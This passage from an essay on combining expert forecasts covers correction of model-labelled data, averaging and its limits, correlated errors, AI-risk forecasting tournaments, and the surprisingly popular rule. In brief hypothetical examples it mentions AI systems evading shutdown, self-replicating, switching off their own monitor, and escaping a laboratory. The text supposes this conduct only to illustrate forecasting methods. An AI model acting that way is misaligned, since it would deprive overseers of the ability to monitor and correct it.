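where π is the comment's chance of being in the sample, here 0.05. If the model marked a comment wrongly, its corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19. That makes no sense for a single comment, but each error in the sample stands for about twenty in the docket. The 30 wrong labels take 600 off the total and the ten missed comments add 200, so the total goes from 1,700 to 1,300, or 13% again.

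Without the model, the analyst would have reported the coders' 14%. The model's labels show that her sample happened to contain slightly more comments on the theme than the docket does. Using these labels also narrows the margin of error from about 3.0 points either way to 2.5, the same gain as having the coders label about 270 more comments. A more accurate model would save them more work.

The method works only if the sample is random and the analyst knows each comment's chance of being in it. If coders pick out the interesting comments instead, the correction will be wrong. To compare companies with universities, the analyst also needs enough hand-coded comments from both, since the model may make different mistakes with each.

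Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels, including this one. Corrections of this kind brought false findings down to the expected rate, but they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model produced false findings about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting them. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong. An accurate margin of error is often too wide to show a difference. Whether the correction is worth making depends on whether a minister would do more harm by acting on a difference that isn't there or by overlooking one that is.

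Correction does very little for minority views. If 50 of the 10,000 comments raise a concern, the sample will contain two or three of them. If the model missed one of those, the corrected total would rise by 20, so the estimate could easily be off by half. Instead, someone has to read every comment that might contain the concern. The method also treats the coders' labels as the truth, so it can't correct for gaps in their codebook.

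### Safeguards for human readers

People who code by hand can use nearly all of this. They can fix the codebook and the headline figure in advance, and use a second coder in place of a second model. The correction also works without a language model. A ministry could have junior staff label every comment and specialists label a random sample, then do the same calculation.

A close reader has fewer options. She can't choose her themes in advance, because she finds them by reading, and she has no labels to correct. She could still commit to the question, the material and the length of the summary before she starts.

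A curator who has seen a model's suggestions can't go back and find out what she would have thought without them. Najera and colleagues had one person label 40 of the food comments, then showed that person the models' labels and allowed changes. The reader changed 21 of the 40, and nine of the new labels were ideas that no model had offered in its first round. In one case, a quotation that a model had picked out persuaded the reader that "less-affluent people" was too narrow a description of who would benefit. That change may well have been an improvement.

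An analyst who uses a model to summarise expert opinion can change one word of the prompt, keep everything else the same and see how the summary changes. Human readers differ in training, politics and patience all at once, so when two of their summaries disagree, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. Models are also easier to abuse, because a curator can try twenty prompts in an afternoon and publish the summary that suits her. A ministry that wants a particular summary from a person has to choose a reader whose views it already knows. A complete log of prompts and results would reveal the curator's selection, but there is no such log of the ministry's, because the readers it passed over never wrote summaries.

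## Whether combined opinion is more accurate

A combined figure can be wrong even if the curator fixed every choice in advance and logged every prompt. Defenders of averaging say the figure will usually be closer to the truth than the experts' own estimates, and that excluding an outlier improves it further if the outlier is noise. Critics reply that the outlier may be right, in which case the analyst has discarded the most accurate estimate.

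Suppose five experts give forecasts of 12, 16, 22, 28 and 32 for the percentage of work hours that AI will assist in some future year. Their mean is 22. If a sixth expert says 82, the mean rises to 32.

| True figure | Error of the mean with the outlier | Error of the mean without her |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 points | 2 points |
| 40% | 8 points | 18 points |

Dropping the outlying forecaster makes the mean more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. Her forecast is the worst of the six in both cases. In the second it is 42 points too high, but it still improves the mean because the other five are all too low. The analyst has to decide whether to keep her forecast before anyone knows the true figure.

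Questions of values are different because they have no true figure to estimate. Suppose an organiser asks what risk of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for cures for most cancers, and five experts say one in a million while the sixth says none at all. The sixth answer can't be noise, so leaving it out would misreport the panel. Averaging the six answers would produce a compromise that nobody proposed.

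### The averaging identity

The argument for averaging has an exact mathematical form. Write x₁, x₂, … xₙ for the experts' estimates, x̄ for their mean and T for the true value. Then

(x̄ − T)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the average estimate equals the mean of the experts' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates. Each expert's error is the sum of two parts, the difference between her estimate and the average (xᵢ − x̄) and the difference between the average and the truth (x̄ − T). Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, and the cross terms add up to zero across the experts because differences from an average always do.

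For the five experts, if the true figure is 20:

| Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 64 | 100 |
| 16 | 16 | 36 |
| 22 | 4 | 0 |
| 28 | 64 | 36 |
| 32 | 144 | 100 |
| Mean | 58.4 | 54.4 |

The difference is 4, the square of the mean's 2-point error. The spread can never be negative, so the mean's squared error can never exceed the experts' average squared error. This holds for any set of numbers, even if the experts know nothing. The political scientist Scott Page, who made the identity widely known, calls it the diversity prediction theorem because, for a given level of individual accuracy, the mean is more accurate when the experts disagree more.

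It also works for probabilities, where T is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error is then called the Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy.

The identity doesn't guarantee that the average will beat the best expert, and it doesn't apply to the median. If two experts say 0 and a third correctly says 90, the median is 0 and its squared error is 8,100, while the three experts' mean squared error is 5,400. The mean is 30, and its squared error is 3,600. Analysts who choose the median because it resists typing errors lose the guarantee that the combined estimate's squared error will be no larger than the experts' average squared error.

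### Errors that experts share

If the true figure is 40 instead of 20, the five experts' mean squared error is 378.4. The spread is still 54.4, so the average's squared error is 324, which means the average is off by 18 points. The experts' answers are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the spread which figure is true.

People often say that errors cancel in a crowd, but only the independent part cancels. Suppose each expert's error is typically 10 points, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical squared error of the average of n experts is then

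10² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Number of experts | Typical error if errors are independent (ρ = 0) | Typical error if ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.0 |

Even with this modest correlation, the first ten experts bring most of the improvement and the next 990 add very little. AI researchers read many of the same papers and use the same systems, so some correlation is almost certain, although nobody knows how much there is on a question such as extinction. A survey's margin of error does not account for this correlation. An organiser with money for more respondents would probably do better to look for people whose training and sources differ from the existing panel's.

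### Rival causal models

Averaging expert opinions assumes that each expert gives an imperfect estimate of the same thing. David Keith, a climate researcher, questioned this assumption in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996). The year before, he and Morgan had asked 16 leading US climate scientists how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Most gave wide, overlapping ranges, but one was confident there would be hardly any warming. Keith argued that when experts hold different theories of how a system works, the share of experts who favour a theory isn't the probability that it is true. Scientists who learned the same theory in the same department, for example, don't give independent estimates.

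Combining opinions can also produce a figure that fits none of the experts' theories. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 50% chance that people will lose control of an AI system and, if they do, a 2% chance of mass deaths. Another puts these chances at 2% and 50%. Both put the overall risk at 1%. An analyst who averages the estimates for each step gets 26% for both, and multiplying them gives 6.8%, nearly seven times the figure on which the two experts agree.

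Morgan made a similar case in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014). He and Keith recommend carrying each expert's view through the whole analysis separately. If every view leads to the same decision, there is no need to combine them. If the decision depends on which expert the policymaker believes, she most needs to know that, and a single average would hide it.

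Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from a reference class of many similar past cases. Astronomers have few asteroid impacts to count, but they have a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider their probabilities guesses that look more precise than they are.

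They add that a good forecasting record wouldn't help much, because scoring rules barely penalize errors about rare events. If the true chance of something is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, her estimate is 100 times too high, but this worsens her Brier score by only about 0.0001 on average. Saying 50% when the true chance is 60% worsens it by about 100 times as much. A forecaster could therefore overstate the chance of every catastrophe a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

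This objection applies to forecasts of extinction and similar events, not to forecasting in general. Narayanan co-wrote the panel paper by Murphy and colleagues, and most of its questions have answers that people will be able to check.

### Decisions that need a number

The usual reply is that a government which refuses to estimate a risk still acts as if it had. Suppose a safety test costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The test is worth its price if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. An official who rejects the test because she considers the probability unknowable makes the same choice as one who thinks it is below 1%, but she gives others no estimate to dispute.

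That is a good argument for thinking about probabilities, but a weaker one for giving a single number, because the official only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 1%. The economist Charles Manski, among others, recommends that analysts report a range when the evidence can't support a single estimate. If experts' estimates run from 2% to 20%, she should buy the test whichever expert is right. If they run from 0.1% to 20%, she can't decide from the range alone.

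She could then use minimax regret, a rule that picks the choice whose worst possible mistake loses the least money. If the risk is 0.1%, the test brings $0.1 billion of benefit, so buying it wastes $0.9 billion. If the risk is 20%, the benefit is $20 billion, so not buying it forgoes a net $19 billion. Under this rule, she would buy the test.

But the answer now depends almost entirely on the highest estimate in the range, which a single very alarmed expert could set. An analyst who trims the range to prevent this must again decide how to treat outliers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, which avoids relying on the highest one. That works for cheap measures such as incident reporting, but less well for a halt to AI development, which makes sense only if the risk is high.

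### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides some evidence on accuracy. In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

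The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move an average forecaster ahead of roughly 84% of the field. Participants also did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public. The gap between the most and least accurate groups within the tournament was small and could have been due to chance.

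Combined opinion does less well when compared with simple rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that individual forecasters didn't beat a rule predicting no change or one extending the current trend. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the first rule but didn't beat the second. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both kinds favour simple rules.

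The participants also shared errors. Four questions asked about AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Result that AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

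Both groups underestimated progress on all four but were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Any weighted average of the two medians would be at least 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the actual amount.

The superforecasters were more sceptical about AI progress than the domain experts, and less accurate on these questions. In the tournament they also gave a lower median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, at 0.38% compared with the experts' 3%. The answers known so far don't show which figure to believe, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. More questions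 will have answers in 2030.

### An exchange of reasons

If experts disagree because each has read different things, their views should move closer after they share what they know, and averaging their opinions would be a quick substitute for that discussion. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues tested this by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to read, forecast and argue for about eight weeks in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises the study, which appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

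The concerned group, all of them domain experts, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. After weeks of debate, neither group had moved much towards the other. The mean of the two medians is 10% and the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%, but neither figure describes what either group believed.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point on average. The two groups disagreed mostly because the sceptics tended to assume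 that the world changes slowly and that extraordinary predictions need extraordinary evidence, while the concerned group thought that building something more capable than humans was itself the extraordinary step.

This supports Keith's position, because the two sides seem to hold rival theories rather than share one theory and differ only through random error. The disagreement could also be ordinary stubbornness. The organisers chose people who already disagreed, and there were only 22 of them. The Delphi study of 272 experts also found its widest disagreement over catastrophe, so the pattern is not unique to this group.

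The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their dispute seems to be about how soon such outcomes could happen and which are likely. A summary that reported only the figures for 2100 would wrongly suggest that the sceptics think AI is safe.

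### A forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems

In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median estimate was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 10% to 50% for 2030 and from 30% to 81% for 2040.

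Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the day after the announcement.

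AI did in 14 months something that the median expert had given a 20% chance of happening within about five years. This single outcome only partly supports the conclusion that the median was wrong and the optimistic quarter of experts were right.

The outcome favours the experts who gave higher probabilities. An expert who said 50% for 2030 gave the event five times the probability that an expert who said 10% did, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by five to one, at least on AI and mathematics. For 2040, the same comparison favours an expert who said 81% over one who said 30% by less than three to one.

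A single result can't show that the median was a bad way to combine the answers. On any one yes-or-no question, about half the panel does better than the median, whatever the outcome. The median's advantage appears only over many questions, when different people beat it each time. If the same people kept beating it on AI questions, that would be a reason to give them more weight. The results of the tournament's four AI questions and this one all point the same way, but they are not five independent tests, because one unexpectedly fast improvement in AI probably explains all of them.

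The outcome is more informative about the experts' reasons. Some who gave low figures thought that current AI could not produce deep new concepts, and one wrote that its new results would be "very easy for top working mathematicians". That argument has failed. Others gave low figures for 2027 and 2030 for a reason that still holds. The institute's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and a prize, and the only earlier prize took more than seven.

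Some high forecasters had relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". People later identified it as Navier-Stokes. OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, solved it about two months after the year and a half was up. Low forecasters had mostly ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk.

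Even the score depends on how the organiser reads the question. It requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution has been found, and doesn't mention the prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, refers to the announcement that a Riemann proof "had been found and formally verified". It also defends an "unhurried" evaluation and announces no award. The organiser might accept this as a credible report or wait for the award, which can't come before the end of 2027 under the two-year rule.

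Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the panel's paper, took the second view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives his forecasts as 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He had nearly ruled out 2027 because of the two-year rule.

| | Forecast for 2027 | Brier score if a report is enough | Brier score if only an award counts |
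|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Lower scores are better, so the same proof puts Mayland either behind or ahead of the median expert. Both of his later forecasts were closer than the panel's to what happened in mathematics. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of that happening before 2030. Alpöge's collaboration with Claude may not qualify under those rules.

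None of this is much help in judging the risk of human extinction from AI. Forecasters who do well on a question about mathematics might also better understand how fast AI is improving, which matters for the risk. But the concerned and the sceptical disagree about whether fast progress would lead to catastrophe, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't test that.

### The surprisingly popular rule

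In averages and majority votes, many uninformed people can outweigh a few well-informed ones. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a remedy in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017). They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer, then pick the answer that is more common than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also predict that most people will say yes, because they know the mistake is common. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the group predicted, so it picks "no" even though most people said yes.

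Suppose 200 experts are asked whether an AI system can switch off its own monitor. If it can, 35% of them will have seen evidence of this. If it can't, 5% will have seen misleading evidence that it can. Every expert knows these two percentages and starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the system can do it. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability given new evidence, an expert who has seen evidence raises her estimate to 64% and answers yes, while one who hasn't lowers his to 15% and answers no.

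Each then predicts what share will say yes. The expert with evidence expects 0.64 × 35% + 0.36 × 5%, which is about 24%. The expert without evidence expects about 9%.

| | The system can switch off its monitor | It can't |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who say yes | 35% | 5% |
| Average prediction of the share saying yes | 15% | 10% |
| Answer that is more common than predicted | Yes | No |

If the system can switch off its monitor, 35% of the experts answer yes, and if it can't, 5% do. The majority says no in both cases, so a vote would be wrong in the first. The rule, which picks the answer that is more common than the experts predicted on average, is right in both. Each expert's prediction of the share of yes answers is a weighted average of 35% and 5%, so the average prediction must fall between them. The actual share is therefore above the average prediction if the system can switch off its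 monitor, and below it if it can't.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on questions including state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and whether skin lesions were cancerous. The rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. All these questions had answers that somebody could look up.

The rule requires a question with a correct answer, so it can't settle a question of values. Respondents also have to answer honestly and have a realistic idea of what the others think. In the DeliberationBank study, members of the public were poor judges of whether their own view was common. Experts who meet at the same conferences may judge this better, or they may know only the views of their own circle.

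Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted can fail, particularly when people overestimate how many others agree with them. Suppose 10% of a panel wrongly believe that an AI system has escaped from a laboratory, and they expect 30% of the panel to agree. The other 90% expect only 5% to believe it. The average prediction is 7.5%, so the rule picks the false belief because 10% hold it.

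Adding the second question to an AI survey would cost very little. It would be most useful where a minority might have seen something the others haven't, such as the results of a safety test inside a company. In Rosenberg's study, the concerned and the sceptical had spent weeks reading each other's arguments about extinction by 2100. If they still disagreed because they weighed the same evidence differently, more worried answers than expected would show only that the panel had underestimated how many of its members were worried.
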